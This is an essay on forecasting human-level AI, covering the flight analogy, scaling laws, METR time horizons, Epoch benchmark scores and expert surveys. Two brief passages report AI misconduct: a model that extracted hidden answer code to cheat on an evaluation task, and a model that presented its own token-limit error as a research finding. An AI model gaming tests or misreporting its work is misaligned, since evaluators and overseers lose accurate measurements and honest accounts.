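Some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because the brain is so complicated and poorly understood. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that this is almost no evidence of difficulty. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for engineers. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth even harder, so evolution had good reason to favour clever specialised parts, and it could test them on millions of animals over millions of generations. The brain would therefore look just as mysterious whether or not a large, simple network could match it. (Byrnes likewise expects AI to arrive before anybody fully understands the brain.)

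Kokotajlo draws an analogy with birds. In the nineteenth century, people could not explain how buzzards soar without flapping, but aeroplane builders never had to copy most of what birds do. Aeroplanes are useful even though they don't flap and use energy much less efficiently than birds. So someone who points to an ability that machines lack has to show both that machines need it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have the main ingredients.

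For flight, Kokotajlo thinks the main ingredient was an engine powerful enough for its weight. The power an aircraft needs in level flight, for each kilogram it weighs, is

$$\frac{P}{m} = \frac{g\,v}{\eta\,(L/D)}$$

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* is the speed, *L*/*D* is the lift-to-drag ratio, and η is the efficiency of the propellers. With values close to those of the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane (13 metres per second, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and an efficiency of 75%), this comes to about 28 watts per kilogram. If the engine is a quarter of the total weight, it has to produce about 113 watts per kilogram of its own weight. The Wrights' engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed about 80 kilograms, so it was only just powerful enough.

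Kokotajlo guessed that aeroplanes would have appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. His assistant then collected data on historical engines, which showed that they reached that level at about the time of the first flights, after a period of steady improvement. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who did it first. But the assistant could not find figures for many engines, much of the steam data includes the weight of the whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one species of bird.

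But a good engine was not enough. Wilbur Wright had written in 1900 that it was possible to fly "without motors, but not without knowledge & skill". In December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River for the second time, although its engine had nearly four times as much power per kilogram as theirs. The Wrights' advantage was that they had learned to control a glider and had measured the lift of many small wings in a wind tunnel. Better wings also let an aeroplane fly with a less powerful engine, since doubling the ratio of lift to drag halves the power needed.

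Kokotajlo can reply that engines kept improving, and that even a crude design would have flown with a hundred times the power. This supports his claim about the decade only for someone who already knows which variable matters. Most blue LED researchers chose the wrong variable when they judged crystals by their defects.

Engineers also knew part of how to build an aeroplane by 1901. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides and published measurements of lift, and engineers had identified lift, power and control as separate problems. Wright's gloomy remark therefore shows that an expert could misjudge how far off a technology was when many of the steps were known. This is weaker support for Yudkowsky's argument, which is about technologies with no known steps.

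Kokotajlo compares the size of a neural network and the length of its training to engine power. He suggests that once developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, the remaining details might take only a few more years. He calls the history of flight weak evidence for this and wants to see more inventions with a counterpart in nature studied. He also takes seriously the objection that machines may need to learn from as little data as people do, and that more computing power may not be enough to make that possible.

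In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects this way of dating AI. He argues that machines use computing power so differently from brains that knowing when they will match a brain's capacity would help forecasters little. He and Kokotajlo agree that not knowing how to build a technology does not make it distant, but they disagree about whether forecasters can use computing power to estimate when AI will arrive.

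### How much can a forecaster infer?

Suppose that 10% of some class of difficult goals will be reached within ten years, and that experts currently have no method for 80% of the goals that will be reached and 95% of those that won't. Learning that experts have no method for a particular goal then lowers its chance of success within ten years from 10% to 8.6%. With these invented figures, Yudkowsky is right that the experts' ignorance adds very little information. But the goal is still unlikely to be reached soon, because few goals in its class are reached within ten years.

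If experts lacked a method for only 20% of the goals that somebody would reach within ten years, learning that they lack one for a particular goal would lower its chance of being reached in that time to 2.3%. Not knowing how to build something is therefore much stronger evidence that it is far off when people usually know the method long before they succeed. How early they know it depends largely on how much work remains after the idea.

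In early December 1938, just before the discovery of fission, nobody knew how to release the atom's energy on a useful scale. A forecaster could still safely have ruled out an atomic power station within five years, because somebody would have had to design and build it after making the discovery. But it would have been a mistake to rule out a working reactor, which took four years from the discovery, while a power station took more than fifteen.

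## What follows for forecasts of AI?

AI developers now have several measures of progress, so forecasters can no longer treat AI as a technology with no known path, as Sandberg and Bostrom reasonably did in 2008. Some of these measures have risen steadily for years. But nobody has a list of the steps left before a machine can do most human jobs, or knows what score on any of the measures would be enough. AI now resembles protein structure prediction in the 2010s, when researchers had a contest to measure progress but no plan for solving the problem.

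### How AI acquired a trend line

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its errors with a number called the loss, which is low if the model gave a high probability to the tokens that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power. Ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11%.

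Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more useful formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

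The group's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two fractions come to 0.08 and 0.16, so the loss is 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing power. It halves the sum of the fractions and brings the loss down to 1.81. In other words, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. (Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, later found that these constants fit the paper's own data poorly, but their corrected version gives a similar curve.)

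Developers could now estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it, which turned part of AI research into routine work. But they had to correct the roadmap early on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, and their model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that had used about as much computing power.

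The formula also predicts loss rather than ability, and nobody can deduce from a loss of 1.81 whether a model could run a small business. Earlier forecasts had a similar gap. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) criticised predictions that AI would arrive once computers reached some level of power. Many of those predictions never showed that this much power would be enough.

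Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI progress now depends less on scaling and more on new research. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, with much bigger computers.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its researchers give models more than a hundred software tasks and fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

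$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that *h* is not the length of time a model can work alone. A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always solved one third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

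In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the update's main figures from The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

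Models would need 5.6 doublings to go from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, they would get there in the middle of 2028, and at the older rate of seven months, in early 2030.

The measurements behind the curve are less reliable than they look. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated times for the rest. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how the model's cheating was counted. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

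The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI originally set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

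In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164, although Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The newsletter also listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 instead of 166, presumably because the scores shift as Epoch AI adds results. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

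### What the scores leave out

Nobody knows how many points on this index correspond to doing a job. Epoch AI investigated this by giving models its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results as it would an employee's. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong and colleagues count this as failure because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models.

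The newest models did no better by the strictest measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have nearly the same score on the index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

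But the choice of tasks partly explains this result. Hong and colleagues had already removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the models will keep failing all the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the job they already do.

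Other tests of whole pieces of work also give lower scores than benchmarks do, but the scores are rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% when the index was released to 15.8% now. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

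A model's score can rise for years with little effect and then suddenly matter. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any one spoils the result. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing the job rises from 1% to 12%. If the rate then rises from 95% to 99%, the chance rises from 36% to 82%. Someone who saw only the score per step would think the first improvement was larger. Real jobs are more forgiving because people and models can notice and correct mistakes, but few benchmarks measure how well a model does that.

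### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when it would arrive. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The data didn't support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

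Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no skill at predicting when AI would arrive, and blamed the lack of feedback. People become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait two decades. The finding doesn't mean that the experts were too optimistic, since a forecast of "16 to 25 years" made in 2012 meant 2028 to 2037, which no longer seems unreasonable.

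Recent forecasts of particular scores do get feedback, and most of them were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the results:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
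|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem, AI researchers | about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a score grows by doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

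These 18 months were unusually fast, and the same forecasters might look too optimistic after a slow period. Also, most of the items measure what models can do in tests or how much customers pay for them. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, asked about something much broader in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that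 happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The headline date of 2050 is earlier than the experts' full view implies, because the "if so" assumes that AGI arrives this century. They gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI comes by 2050, which makes a 40% chance overall by 2050. The date by which they thought AGI more likely than not is closer to 2057.

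The same experts predicted much slower progress than occurred on a narrower question. Their median forecast for when a model would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2030. When the survey began, the best model achieved that rate on 1.5-hour tasks, so the forecast implied that task length would double about every 20 months, far slower than either of METR's trends. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

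This is a good reason to move their AGI date earlier, but it's hard to say by how much. The definition covers every occupation, so just one that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years, and Epoch AI's test suggests that models can pass benchmarks long before they can take over a job. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about every benchmark and still be roughly right about when AGI arrives.

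### Lists of missing ingredients

Many people who expect a longer wait point to abilities that current models lack. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the main one was continual learning. An employee becomes useful over months by learning from mistakes and picking up context, whereas a model starts each session much as it started the last. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

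Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company called AMI Labs, wants systems that "understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason" and plan. He thinks language models won't achieve this, and that a machine needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis listed continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as things current systems lack. Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people do.

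None of them concludes from this that AI is very far off. Patel gave an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032. Hassabis has said five to ten years and Sutskever five to twenty. Their dates are mostly earlier than the expert panel's.

Earlier lists had mixed success. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs lacked human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity and telling what matters from what doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues call this work very prescient. Although Dreyfus was an outsider, his work proved far more reliable than the Dartmouth proposal. Programs made of hand-written rules never acquired these abilities, and learned systems had largely acquired them only after about half a century.

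More recent lists went out of date faster. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named four breakthroughs still to come: understanding language with common sense, building up concepts cumulatively, discovering useful high-level actions, and managing one's own thinking. Language models acquired the first within about four years, mainly by getting larger. They have made considerable progress on the last two, since they can break long tasks into steps and spend longer thinking about hard ones. Only the second, cumulative learning, is still clearly missing, and it appears on current lists under another name.

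LeCun made a more specific prediction in January 2022, that no model trained only on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because nobody writes this down. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

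Most of these people were right about what models lacked at the time, but they wrongly assumed that somebody would have to supply each ability separately. So far, one of the four ingredients on Russell's list has needed its own idea. If each ingredient on a list of three independently had the same one-in-four chance of needing one, there would be a 42% chance that none of them did. One list of four is a tiny sample, but it illustrates how much the argument depends on assuming that every ingredient needs its own idea.

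A list of missing abilities is better evidence for delay if its author can explain why current methods will not produce them, as Dreyfus did for rule-based programs. The evidence is also stronger if an ability has not improved as models have grown. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models on ten abilities. The total rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. That ability had not improved in more than two years of larger models, so it was a better candidate for a real obstacle than the ones that were improving. The goal must also require the missing ability. For example, a model that cannot store new long-term memories may still prove theorems, but it would manage an office poorly.

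### Can computing power buy ideas?

The distinction between grind and insight assumes that money can't reliably produce ideas. This year's results in mathematics suggest that it sometimes can. Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of finding the missing idea. Researchers who make 100 attempts a year have an even chance of finding it within about seven years. A company that runs 3,000 attempts in a month has a 95% chance of finding it by the end of the month. This works only if the attempts differ from one another and somebody can check them without much effort. If every copy of a model overlooks the same ideas, running more copies achieves very little.

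AI research partly meets these conditions, because developers can test many improvements on a computer. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable wrote a program for graphics chips that ran 18.7 times as fast as an already optimised version. The best earlier attempt was 14.4 times as fast. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Newsroom America, another METR study, heavily redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts expect AI that improves AI to cause an explosion of capabilities.

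If AI speeds up thinking more than experiments and construction, it could change which route arrives first, because it helps most where finding the idea was the main obstacle. Suppose a mapped route needs 2 years of thinking and 10 years of experiments and construction, while an unmapped one needs 20 years to find the idea and 5 to build it. The mapped route arrives after 12 years and the unmapped one after 25. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster and changes nothing else, the mapped route takes 10.2 years and the unmapped one takes 7.

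They help much less where each idea needs a slow physical test, as with batteries or the walls of a fusion reactor. If the unmapped route in the example needed 15 years of building instead of 5, it would take 17 years even with the faster thinking, and the mapped route would again arrive first. AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the best test of an idea for a large model is often an expensive training run on chips that somebody has to manufacture and power.

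Adoption takes time as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that organisations will take decades to absorb AI, even if its abilities improve quickly, because they have to redesign work and find out where the systems fail. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish it.

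A forecaster therefore has to consider how people will check the missing idea. If a computer can check it, the historical rate of discovery is no longer a safe guide. Past rates are still useful when the check needs a laboratory or a building site, because the longest physical steps still set a minimum time.

### Rules for forecasters

A forecast of AI is more useful if it gives probabilities for several dates instead of one year, because other people can then check more than its median. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, made such a forecast about his own job. He gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of that year, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, these two points imply a log-standard deviation of about 0.7 and a 95% chance by the mid-2030s.

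Forecasters should also check that their range is wide enough. The expert panel's dates for AGI imply a log-standard deviation of roughly 0.8, which is narrow for a forecast more than twenty years ahead. Widening it to 1.2, the figure used earlier for an unmapped route, leaves the median at 2050 but raises the chance of AGI by 2031 from about 2.5% to about 10%. People who feel uncertain tend to move their date later, but uncertainty should also lead them to give early dates more probability.

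Forecasts of AI should allow extra time for hidden obstacles between reaching a benchmark score and reaching the actual goal, where Epoch AI keeps finding problems. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been too slow, so adding time to them would probably make them less accurate. Past overruns are a better guide to how much time to add than a list of things that might go wrong. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18, so their predicted times should be multiplied by between one and three. The faster METR trend gives 20 months until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, and multiplying that by the same factor gives a range from mid-2028 to late 2031.

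A forecast of AI should count every approach that somebody is seriously pursuing. Someone persuaded by LeCun that language models will stall would still need to estimate the chance of success for each alternative, including his world models, continual learning, and brain-inspired designs. Most of these approaches need the same chips and investors, so their chances are not independent.

Finally, forecasters can watch for when progress becomes measurable on a problem with no known path to a solution. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, models could solve less than 2% of its problems, and less than two years later they could solve 94%. A sensible forecaster would have switched from historical rates to the trend in scores once they had risen clearly several times and more than one company's models were improving. For continual learning, forecasters could decide now which test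 to follow and what score would change their forecast. Someone should also test the models on a sample of the real work every few months, and keep tasks in the sample after the models master them.
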